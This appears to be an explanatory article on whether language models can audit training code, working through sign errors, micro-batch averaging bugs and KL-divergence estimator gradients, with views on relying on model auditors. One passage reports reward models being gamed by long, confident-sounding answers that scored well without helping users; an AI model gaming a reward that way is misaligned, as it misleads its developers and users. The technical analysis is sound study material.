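# Can language models reliably audit the mathematics of machine learning training code?

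## What has to be right in training code, and what an audit checks

Training code improves a machine-learning model by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains, in small steps so that some measured quantity rises or falls. A large language model has billions of parameters. Developers choose the quantity, express it as a formula, and write instructions that a computer carries out many thousands of times. If the instructions get one sign or one average in the formula wrong, the program usually still runs to the end, but it produces a different model from the one the developers intended.

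Auditing training code means reading or testing it to find such errors. The errors at issue are mainly honest mistakes by people or models, rather than sabotage. Whether language models can audit reliably is an open question. It matters most where AI systems both write and review the code, because a person may never look at the faulty line.

### From an aim to a few lines of code

The simplest way to train a language model further is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly the model does on the examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, averaged over those tokens. A token with probability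 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A routine called the optimiser moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

Each cycle uses a sample of the examples, called a batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives a batch size of 256 prompts for fine-tuning the open model OLMo 2. A batch often does not fit into a processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before updating the parameters. The sum should equal the gradient from a single pass over the whole batch. The program also masks the question's tokens, or leaves them out of the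 loss, because the model should learn to answer questions rather than predict them.

In reinforcement learning on model outputs, the model writes its own answers instead of training on ready-made ones. A procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Turning the goal into a program takes more steps here, so there are more places to make a mistake.

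A developer who wants a model to get better at mathematics without otherwise changing has to turn that aim into something a computer can measure. "Better at mathematics" could mean sound reasoning, correct results or clear explanations. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes a common choice, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A model that reasons badly but reaches the right answer then earns full reward. The reward can depart further from the developer's aim when it comes from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident-sounding answers, which scored well but helped users no more than before.

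Next comes the objective, the quantity that training should raise, written as a formula:

J = average reward − β × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the model in training, which the literature calls the policy, and q is the reference model, a frozen copy of p from before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers that p writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability for the answer to q's. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as p drifts away. The number β sets the weight of this KL penalty, which represents the second half of the aim, that the model should otherwise stay as it was. A developer can already slip here by swapping p and q, which gives another legitimate formula with a different effect. As Lambert explains, the version above penalises the model for favouring text that is improbable under the reference model,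 while the swapped version penalises it for abandoning text that is likely under the reference model.

No computer can evaluate J exactly, because the averages run over every answer the model could possibly write. The program has to work from samples, using an estimator. What it needs is the gradient of J rather than J itself. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introductory course on reinforcement learning, derives the standard estimator for the reward part. With N sampled answers it is

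g = (1/N) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the answer that the model wrote, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the parameters. Aᵢ is the advantage of the answer: its reward minus a baseline, which represents the reward one would have expected. A suitable baseline makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average unchanged. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues the model wrote five answers to each problem, and the baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four. If two of the five are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so training makes the former more probable and the latter less.

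The typical risk at this step is a biased gradient, which is wrong even when averaged over many samples. The KL penalty needs its own estimator, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average for the KL itself and still give the wrong gradient when the program differentiates it.

The last step is code. Leaving out the KL penalty, the core of it in PyTorch, a widely used library for such programs, comes to four lines:

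```
optimizer.zero_grad()                   # clear the old gradient
loss = -(advantage * log_prob).mean()   # turn the objective into a loss
loss.backward()                         # compute the new gradient
optimizer.step()                        # move the parameters
```

Each of these lines depends on a convention the reader has to know. The minus sign is there because optimisers lower a loss, whereas the objective should go up. The call to `mean()` can average over answers or over tokens, and Lambert sets out three common schemes that give long answers different weight. The first line is necessary because PyTorch adds each new gradient to those already stored. This accumulation makes micro-batches possible, but without the first line the program would update its parameters using the sum of all gradients so far. Training on many processors introduces more possible errors. *TTrace* (2025)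 collects silent bugs from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for large-scale training, including operations that received outdated or wrongly scaled inputs. It also reports three previously unknown bugs, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

### Why the program does not crash

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that makes the computation wrong without causing a crash, a hang or an error message. Such a bug is harder to notice than a crash, which stops the program and usually produces a message that points to a line. Training code is prone to silent bugs because most of it multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers. An array with the wrong sign still has the right shape and type, so the next operation runs without an error.

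A network can learn to compensate for a fault in its training code, which hides the fault. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2019), gives the example of a programmer who mirrors some training images to add variety but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still work quite well, because it learns to recognise mirrored images and flip its predictions for them. In Karpathy's experience, most misconfigured networks "will train but silently work a bit worse".

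Developers mostly watch the loss curve, which is weak evidence that the training code is correct. The optimiser lowers whatever loss the code computes, so the curve can slope down as expected even when the code computes the wrong loss. The curve is even less informative in reinforcement learning. The "loss" in the four lines above has the right gradient at the current parameters but does not measure performance, and OpenAI warns readers, "The loss function means nothing." Average reward is a better guide, but it depends on the reward code, and an error there corrupts both the reward curve and the training.

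*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Hugging Face's 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 384 processors over three and a half months. Several processors held identical copies of some layers. For those layers, an optimiser library applied gradient clipping, a cap on the size of the gradient, on the first processor only, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the bug only after ten days, while investigating a different error.

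A silent bug can still have symptoms. Hong, Sun and colleagues, in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, collected 365 silent bugs from the PyTorch forum and found that around 80% led to abnormal output, such as a loss that would not fall. The hard part was tracing the symptom to its cause. For instance, a developer whose code is missing the line that clears the gradient may clean up the data, see better results, and conclude that the data were at fault. People post on a forum when they notice something odd, so the collection misses errors that nobody suspects, such as one that lowers a model's accuracy by two points. The 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied have a similar limitation, because they kept only well-documented cases with a known cause. Neither collection measures how often silent errors occur in working code, and both probably overrepresent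 the more conspicuous ones.

### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask three different questions about the same program, and success on one is poor evidence of success on the others.

An audit can check whether the code matches the formula. The auditor compares the program term by term with a specification, such as the equations in a paper, and does not have to know what the formula is for. Mismatches include a lost minus sign or an average over the wrong set of tokens.

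An audit also has to check whether the formula matches the aim, because code can follow its specification exactly and still train the wrong thing. GRPO, a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is biased, so training does not optimise the intended objective J. A program that implements GRPO exactly therefore matches its specification but not its aim. To notice this, an auditor has to redo a derivation, which is a different skill from comparing code with its specification. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, this configuration trained stably, but the one with an unbiased gradient produced better models.

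An audit has to check for missing steps. An omission leaves no suspicious line to find, so the auditor has to know what a complete program would contain and notice what is missing. Hong and colleagues list missing operations among the common patterns in their collection, along with redundant and misplaced ones. The usual example is a forgotten call to `zero_grad()`. A specification may not help the auditor catch it, because the equations for a gradient step have no symbol for clearing the previous gradient.

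Some errors can't be found with any of the three questions if the auditor reads only the developer's own program. Of the errors Jiang and colleagues studied, 32% came from user code and 32% from the underlying frameworks. Most of the rest came from mathematical operators, hardware and compilers. The BLOOM error was in a library that the developers had imported.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

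Suppose an auditor examines 100 programs, of which 20 contain one error each and 80 are correct. It reports an error in 24 of them. It names the real error in 16 of those 24, and the other 8 are correct programs.

Recall is the share of the real errors that the auditor found, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that were right, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it flagged, 8 of 80, or 10%. A report should count as right only if it names the actual error, so an auditor that flags a faulty program for an error it doesn't contain should get no credit.

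Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same auditor checks 1,000 programs with the same 20 errors among them, and its recall and 10% false-alarm rate are unchanged, it still finds 16 errors but also flags 98 of the 980 correct programs. Its precision drops from 67% to 14%. An auditor can therefore look far more useful on a test set in which a fifth of the programs are faulty than it would be on code where errors are rare. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not change merely because errors become rarer, although they can change if the errors or the programs are of a different kind.

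### What "reliably" could mean

People who ask whether a model audits reliably may mean any of three standards, and the same results can meet one but not another.

The first is that the model finds more errors than a competent person would in the same code and time. This can be true even if both do badly. Hong and colleagues note that developers with more than a year of experience still post questions about "simple" silent bugs, so the human standard is not especially high. If a person finds 12 of the 20 errors in the example and the model finds 16, the model does better but still misses 4.

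A model could also be good enough to assist a person who stays responsible for the code and uses the model's reports as leads. The model helps when it finds a real error that the person would have overlooked, and an error it misses does no harm as long as the person checks as carefully as before. The main drawback is the time spent on false reports. At a precision of 67%, most developers would probably keep reading the reports, but at 14% they would have to work through about six false reports for each real error.

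By far the hardest standard for a model to meet is being good enough to stand alone, because nobody checks the code after the model passes it and every error it misses goes into the training run. Recall has to be high, especially for the most damaging errors, and someone has to know that it is high for the kind of code being audited. Adding a second auditor model helps only to the extent that it misses different errors. Two auditors that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones.

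## Sign, averaging and estimator errors worked through

How hard an error is to find depends largely on how much mathematics the auditor has to reconstruct. An auditor can spot a lost minus sign just by knowing which way the optimiser should move. A line that averages incorrectly can look right until the auditor considers the rest of the batch. Finding a biased gradient for the KL penalty takes a derivation, and specialists still disagree about whether the best-known case is an error.

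### A lost minus sign

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write the update that raises J as adding to the parameters a small multiple of A ∇ log p − β ∇KL. Because the code gives the optimiser a loss to lower, both signs change:

```
policy_loss = -(advantage * log_prob).mean()
loss = policy_loss + beta * kl
```

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, and a single parameter θ controls that probability. Let θ be the log-odds, or logit, of a correct answer, which is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Two of five sampled answers are again correct, with advantages of 0.75 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. Raising θ slightly changes log p at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a correct answer and −0.4 for a wrong one. The gradient estimate is

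g = [2 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.5) × (−0.4)] / 5 = 0.3

With a step size of 1, the correct code raises θ to −0.11 and the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 47%. Without the minus sign, the same step lowers θ to −0.71 and the probability to 33%.

The missing minus sign is hard to detect from the loss, which is 0.12 with the sign and −0.12 without it, because both are ordinary values for this kind of loss. Average reward falls from the start, which makes the error visible within a few updates. Once every sampled answer is wrong, all rewards equal the baseline, all advantages are zero and training stalls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs on one or a few processors, describes the same stall on tasks that the starting model can never solve. Someone who sees only the flat end of the curve could therefore conclude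 that the questions were too hard.

A flipped sign in the penalty is much quieter. The formula for J contains −β × KL, and a programmer who copies that minus into the loss writes `policy_loss - beta * kl`, which favours drifting away from the reference model. The first update is unaffected, because the model still equals its reference and the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. After that, the size of the effect depends on β. In the example with one parameter, the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p), and the gradient of the penalty is

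β × p(1 − p) × (θ − θ_q)

where θ_q is the reference model's log-odds. Take β = 0.001, a value that Verma used in one run, and suppose training has raised the model from 40% to 93%, a change of 3 in θ. The correct penalty makes the update 0.3% smaller, and the flipped one makes it 0.3% larger. Nobody would notice that in a reward curve.

The damage from a flipped KL penalty shows up in choices that don't affect the reward. If two wordings of an answer are equally correct, the advantages favour neither on average, so the penalty is the only systematic influence on which one the model uses. A correct penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's mix of wordings, while a flipped one pushes it away, and pushes harder the further it has gone. The logged KL divergence then rises, but it also rises in a healthy run, so an auditor needs to know roughly how fast it should rise at a given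 β.

The right sign also depends on where the penalty is. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put it in the reward. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on the modified reward

R = r − β log(p/q)

where r is the score from a model trained on human ratings. The minus before β is correct here, because training raises the reward. The same minus in a loss would be wrong, and an auditor who checks the line without asking which quantity it belongs to has an even chance of getting it right.

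This project also produced the best-known sign error in the field. One of its tasks was to continue a text with positive sentiment. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code cleanup flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R in the formula above gives −r + β log(p/q), which usually leads to incoherent text because it favours text that is improbable under the reference model. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which restored its original sign, so the model in effect maximised −r − β log(p/q). It learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. Because raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocuous openings. The developers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like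 Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt a production line, would have let any rater stop the training.

Anyone who read a few samples would have known something was wrong. The reward curve could have been less helpful than it is when the loss is missing its minus sign, because if a program logs the same flipped reward it trains on, the curve rises just as it does in a healthy run. To find such an error in the code, an auditor has to follow the sign from the human rating to the optimiser and count the reversals. Fixing only one of two flipped signs would have left the program wrong in a different way.

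Comparing the code with the paper would not settle every sign either. Ziegler and colleagues call their formula for training the reward model a loss, but it is the average log-probability of the option that people chose, with no minus sign in front. Minimising it as printed would train the model to give the preferred text the lowest score. Readers who know the convention supply the missing sign, but an auditor that compares symbols literally would report an error in code that correctly includes it.

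### A mean of means

A natural way to write the loop over micro-batches is to average the loss within each one and then average the results:

```
for batch in micro_batches:
    loss = token_losses(batch).mean() / len(micro_batches)
    loss.backward()
```

Here `token_losses` returns the losses of the unmasked tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 such tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and another has 90 with a loss of 1.0 each. The loop gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, but the mean over all 100 tokens is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1.

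The difference comes from the weights. In the true mean, every token has weight 1/100. In the loop, each token in the short micro-batch has weight 1/20 and each token in the long one has weight 1/180, so a token counts nine times as much if it happens to be in the short one. In general, if micro-batches have m tokens and an average loss of ℓ,

mean of means − true mean = −Cov(m, ℓ) / average m

where Cov is the covariance between length and average loss across the micro-batches, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. In the example it is −20 and the average length is 50, which gives the difference of 0.4. The same formula holds for each entry of the gradient, with the average gradient in place of ℓ. The loss can therefore agree by coincidence while the gradient is wrong.

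If every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, the covariance is zero and the two calculations agree exactly. Pretraining data usually meets this condition because developers pack it. They join documents into one long stream and cut it into blocks of equal length, and every token counts towards the loss. A loop that averages the micro-batch averages is correct for such data, so any test that uses packed data will pass. The error appears when someone reuses the loop unchanged for fine-tuning, where answers differ in length and the questions are masked.

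Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how this error was found in widely used training software. A researcher had pointed it out in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, then trained with 16 texts per update and split them into different numbers of micro-batches. The loss curves should have been identical, but the loss was higher with more micro-batches. Adding up the gradients at higher numerical precision had made no difference, which was evidence against a popular explanation, rounding error. Unsloth found the cause by removing the division from the loss, after which all the curves matched.

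The effect on the trained parameters was modest. Unsloth found that their distance from the parameters of a run without splitting grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, and it attributed 0.0068 to rounding. Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty version always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length. If the 10 tokens had a loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a loss of 2.0, the faulty version would give 1.5 where the true mean is 1.9. An auditor who looks only for a loss that is too high would miss the cases where it is too low.

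A single run has no visible symptom, because nobody knows in advance whether the loss should be 1.1 or 1.5. The sign of trouble is that results change with the number of micro-batches, which should affect only memory use. The repair is to count the tokens first and divide every sum by the same total:

```
total = sum(count_targets(b) for b in micro_batches)
for batch in micro_batches:
    loss = token_losses(batch).sum() / total
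    loss.backward()
```

Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for its Transformers library, describes this repair and two details that an auditor could get wrong. The library passes the total to the loss function as the argument `num_items_in_batch`. If a custom loss function lacks that argument, the library divides by the number of micro-batches, which brings back the old error whenever the custom function averages over tokens. The other detail is which tokens to count. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first token of a text is not a prediction target, and a ten-token text has nine targets. Counting all ten would make the gradient 10% too small for a batch of such texts but would hardly matter for texts of several thousand tokens.

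An auditor also has to know PyTorch's defaults, because its cross-entropy function averages by default, even if the word "mean" never appears in the code. The same mistake can happen across processors when each one averages over its own tokens. Verma lists a related bug in veRL, a library for reinforcement learning on language models. When an answer never reached its end marker, the program treated the padding that filled the rest of the array as part of the answer, so the padding entered the policy loss, the KL penalty and the normalisation of the advantages. Verma considers this the most dangerous bug in its group because it can distort a whole run without an error message.

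The correct average is less clear in reinforcement learning. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token's term in the gradient of J is weighted by the answer's full advantage. Dividing the whole batch by one total changes only the size of the step, but dividing each answer by its own length also changes the direction. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.5, averaging within each answer gives each token a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training discourages wrong answers less when they are long.

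GRPO's objective divides by the length of each answer. But Verma attributes the length bias to averaging over all tokens, recommends averaging within each answer instead, and writes that no GRPO paper's objective contains the bias. The arithmetic above supports the opposite conclusion, since the thinly spread penalty that Verma describes arises when the program averages within answers. Verma does report that one run first showed a stable reward signal after switching to averaging within answers, but that run changed its reward at the same time. If a practitioner with long experience of these failures can get the direction of the bias wrong, a language model that learned from such texts may well repeat the mistake with confidence.

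### Three estimators for one divergence

The program has to estimate the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q), from the model's own answers. For a sampled answer y, let w = q(y)/p(y). Most programs use one of three estimators, which the researcher John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)² / 2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is simply the quantity inside the average, so its average is the KL divergence. The average of k3 is the KL divergence too, because w averages to Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1, and the extra w − 1 therefore adds nothing. What it does is reduce the noise, and it also ensures that k3 is never negative. k2 is wrong on average, although it is close when p and q are close.

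All this concerns the value of the estimate, whereas training uses its gradient. The true gradient follows from the product rule, since p appears in Σ p log(p/q) both as a weight and inside the logarithm:

∇KL(p‖q) = Σ (∇p) log(p/q) + Σ p ∇ log p

The second sum equals Σ ∇p, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Replacing ∇p with p ∇ log p in the first sum shows that the true gradient is the average of log(p/q) ∇ log p over the model's own answers.

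A program that uses an estimator as a loss computes something else. PyTorch differentiates the estimator at the answers the model has already written, and ignores the fact that a change in the parameters would also change which answers it writes. The average gradients are then

k1: average of ∇ log p = 0

k2: average of log(p/q) ∇ log p = ∇KL(p‖q)

k3: average of (1 − w) ∇ log p = −Σ q ∇ log p = ∇KL(q‖p)

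k1 gives no penalty, and k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. In the last line, multiplying by w turns an average over the model's answers into one over the reference model's answers, so k3 gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

A case with only two possible answers, A and B, shows the size of the discrepancy. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9, and the model in training gives it probability p. The log-odds of A are θ_q under the reference model and θ under the model in training. The true gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(θ − θ_q), and the k3 gradient simplifies to p − 0.9.

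| | Average value at p = 0.5 | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Gradient at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.511 | −0.549 | −0.067 |
| k1 as loss | 0.511 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 as loss | 0.734 | −0.549 | −0.067 |
| k3 as loss | 0.511 | −0.400 | −0.890 |

When the gradient is negative, the optimiser raises the probability of A, which moves the model back towards the reference. At p = 0.5, the pull from k3 is about a quarter too weak. At p = 0.01, it is 13 times too strong, because the swapped divergence heavily penalises a model for assigning low probability to text that is likely under the reference model.

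Nearly all of that strong pull comes from the one answer in a hundred that is A. Its gradient is −88 with k3 and −4.5 with k2. Most small batches contain no A, so the penalty has little effect on them, but a batch with an A produces a spike. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports such spikes in diffusion language models, which write text by refining many tokens together. In its experiments, training was severely unstable with k3, the model drifted without limit with k1, and training stayed steady with k2.

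The code gives little away:

```
log_ratio = log_p - log_q
k3 = exp(-log_ratio) - 1 + log_ratio
loss = policy_loss + beta * k3.mean()
```

Every line matches the definition. A developer who logs the value of k3 sees a correct estimate of the KL divergence, because the value is unbiased. If k1 replaced k3, the log would still be correct, but the model would train as if β were zero, apart from some added noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out that the effect of k3 is accidental. The entire penalty comes from the extra term w − 1, which looks like an optional way to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number scales the penalty by that number but leaves the average value of the estimate unchanged.

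A run with k3 also converges to a different model than a run with the intended penalty. The same paper derives both end points for the simple case in which an answer is a single choice. With the intended penalty, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(r/β), where r is the reward. With k3 in the loss, the probability is βq/(λ − r), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The model then ends up answering correctly 99.96% of the time with the intended penalty and 91% of the time with k3. In both runs the developer would see the reward rise and level off.

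Zhang and Ba give several estimators for which the value and the gradient are both right. One of them looks like this in code, where `detach()` makes PyTorch treat a quantity as a constant:

```
r = exp(log_p - log_p.detach())
kl = r * (log_p - log_q).detach()
```

The value of `r` is always 1, but its gradient is ∇ log p, and the penalty affects training only through that gradient. An auditor who removed the first line as redundant would disable the penalty.

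### The same estimator in the reward

A program can also subtract β times the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. It then treats the estimate as a plain number, and the gradient is the average of the estimate times ∇ log p. With k1, this is the average of log(p/q) ∇ log p, which is the true gradient, so k1 is exactly right in the reward even though it has no effect in the loss.

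With k3, the gradient becomes ∇KL(p‖q) − ∇KL(q‖p). In the two-answer case, this is −0.149 at p = 0.5, which is in the right direction but weak. At p = 0.01 it is +0.82, so the penalty pushes the model further from its reference. This happens because k3 is very large, about 84, for an answer that has high probability under the reference model but that the model rarely writes. Subtracting k3 from the reward trains the model to write that answer even less often.

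Each placement supplies one of the two parts of the product rule for the estimator. If a program uses k3 in both places, the parts add up to the true gradient, −0.400 − 0.149 = −0.549. This code appears to count the penalty twice, so an auditor who does not redo the derivation would probably report it as an error.

Shah and colleagues tested what these differences do in practice. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, leaving out k2, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. For the two stable configurations, they compared the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. They sampled 32 answers to each question and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds.

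With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for both models. Where it was stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did without any penalty, as expected given the zero gradient. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance, and the reversed sign in the two-answer case suggests one way the collapse could happen. Only k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable with both models.

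Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on the science questions. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science. In a shorter experiment with Qwen, Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss. Every version with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss alone, including the one that used k3 in both places. This makes it more likely that the bias matters, rather than some other property of k3.

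The evidence is limited because the models are small by current standards and the tasks have answers that a program can check. Shah and colleagues tracked how varied the model's outputs were and how far the model had moved from the reference, but concluded that neither measure explained the difference. Lower values of β also gave better results throughout, and in an additional experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, the best run had no penalty. The results support using an unbiased gradient if one wants a KL penalty, but they do not show that using k3 in the loss gives much worse results than leaving the penalty out.

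### The case for k3 in the loss

k3 in the loss is a standard part of GRPO, and many successful training runs have used it. Close to the reference model, it is nearly exact. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.88, the true gradient is −0.022 and the k3 gradient is −0.020. Without a reward, both versions of the divergence have the same minimum, at which the model equals its reference. Verma writes that the penalty "barely regularizes" when k3 is in the loss, but that description fits k1 much better.

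It also held when none of the four configurations had an unbiased gradient. To save time, large training runs often train the model on answers written by a slightly older version of it. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle, using answers up to 20 versions old. Training was stable with either k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, but unstable without a penalty. In a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, k1 in the reward again gave the better model.

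An early token in an answer affects all the text that follows, so the exact gradient of J accounts for each token's own divergence from the reference model and that of every later token. A penalty computed token by token in the loss leaves out the later divergence, whichever estimator it uses. Zhang and Ba argue that this is preferable for reasoning tasks, where answers are long, rewards are reliable and, in their experience, including the later divergence does not help. They recommend a per-token penalty in the loss, even though the version for whole answers "may seem more 'correct'" for the stated objective. A small reasoning model trained with their method scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. Their method also replaced the fixed reference model with a slowly moving one, so the gain is not evidence for the placement of the penalty alone. The gain does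 not support k3 itself either, because their estimator has an unbiased gradient for each token.

Moving the penalty into the reward can also introduce an error. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division distorts a penalty that is already part of the reward. For example, when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards before the penalty are equal and only the penalties differ. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, so the penalty has the same strength whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. Yao and colleagues report that training with this combination collapsed. They instead add the penalty after computing the advantages, and include the penalty for later tokens.

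The main experiments of Shah and colleagues used advantages without that division, so their recommendation is compatible with the warning from Yao and colleagues. Verma makes a general recommendation to put k1 in the reward, arguing that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the gradient wrong. A developer following this advice in a standard GRPO program would replace one questionable gradient with another. The right place for the penalty depends on how the program computes advantages, which may happen in a different file.

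### Wrong code and questionable formulas

With the missing minus sign and the mean of means, the program computes something different from the written formula it was meant to implement. Once an auditor has pointed out the difference, hardly anyone would defend the code. A test that compares the program's gradient with an exact one on a small example can confirm either error.

k3 in the loss is usually not a departure, because GRPO's formula includes it. Whether its biased gradient matters depends on what the developers want from the penalty. A developer who is reproducing a published GRPO result needs the biased gradient. Someone who chose β on the assumption that the penalty measures KL(p‖q) has a real problem.

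An auditor who quietly "corrects" k3 can therefore do harm, because the program will no longer match the experiments it is meant to reproduce. It is more useful to report that the code follows its specification but that the specification has a biased gradient for J, and to leave the decision to whoever set the aim. The distinction also affects how auditors are scored. A report that k3 in the loss is an error counts as a false alarm if the standard is the specification, but as a hit if the standard is the objective J.

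## Four views on whether models can be relied on

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a language model to find errors like these. Some think models already catch most errors where there is a definite right answer. Others would use models only as assistants. Still others would replace reading code with tests and proofs, and some worry mainly about which errors go undetected. Several of the researchers below hold more than one of these views.

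### Models already find most exact errors

The optimistic view concerns errors that someone can state exactly, such as a wrong sign or an invalid step in a derivation. Finding one takes knowledge of mathematics and careful reading. Human reviewers often lack the time to read carefully, while a model can easily reread every line.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. They restricted it to mistakes with "a clear right-or-wrong answer", excluding matters such as novelty or writing quality. In one peer-reviewed paper, the checker found that the derivation of the main objective had replaced the logarithm of an integral with the integral of a logarithm. It also found most of the errors that the researchers planted in their own papers. The researchers attribute many of its false alarms to faulty text recognition,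 a problem that would not arise with training code, which is already plain text.

Progress in mathematics suggests that models will get better at auditing training code. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI systems using Lean have solved problems that had been open for decades. One mathematician working with an AI agent wrote out the prime number theorem in Lean in three weeks, while an earlier version took dozens of people more than a year. The Peterman Post, a newsletter, describes how OpenAI and other laboratories generate massive candidate proofs for unsolved problems and use Lean to verify them. A model that can prove a new theorem should have no trouble differentiating k3, which takes a few lines.

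A model's success at proving theorems is weaker evidence that it can audit code than it seems. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the model can try again until one passes. A model auditing training code gets no such signal when it overlooks a line. It also has to notice that there is something to derive. For example, the gradient of k3 is easy to work out once someone asks for it, but nothing in the code prompts the auditor to do so.

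### Models can assist but should not have the last word

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested how well models find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. They conclude that models show promise as assistants, but that nobody should yet use them as the "sole arbiter of a paper's validity". Their main reason is that a human reviewer can look into a false alarm and dismiss it, whereas missed discrepancies "silently provide false assurance".

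How much assurance a pass should give depends on the auditor's recall. Consider again the 100 programs of which 20 contain an error, and an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It passes 76 programs, 4 of them faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of an error from 20% to about 5%. With a recall of 50%, it passes 82 programs, 10 of them faulty, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 12%. That is still evidence that the program is correct, but it would be a serious mistake to read "no errors found" as "no errors".

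The view also rests on the claim that people are tempted to stop checking a good assistant's work. De Moura quotes Karpathy on accepting every change a model proposes: "I don't read the diffs anymore." Karpathy later described a more cautious way of working for code that matters. A team that stops reading the changes is in effect relying on the model to judge whether they are correct, even if the team never decided to do so.

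### Reading is the wrong check

Another view is that reading code is a poor way to find silent errors, whether a person or a model does the reading. Jiang and colleagues call manual methods "time-consuming, ineffective, and impractical". They also think it "nearly impossible" to remove all bugs by static methods, which analyse a program without running it, because many bugs appear only with particular data, hardware or scale. Their tool, TrainCheck, monitors a training run and reports violations of rules it has inferred from healthy runs. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, describe the signals developers usually rely on as "coarse, noisy".

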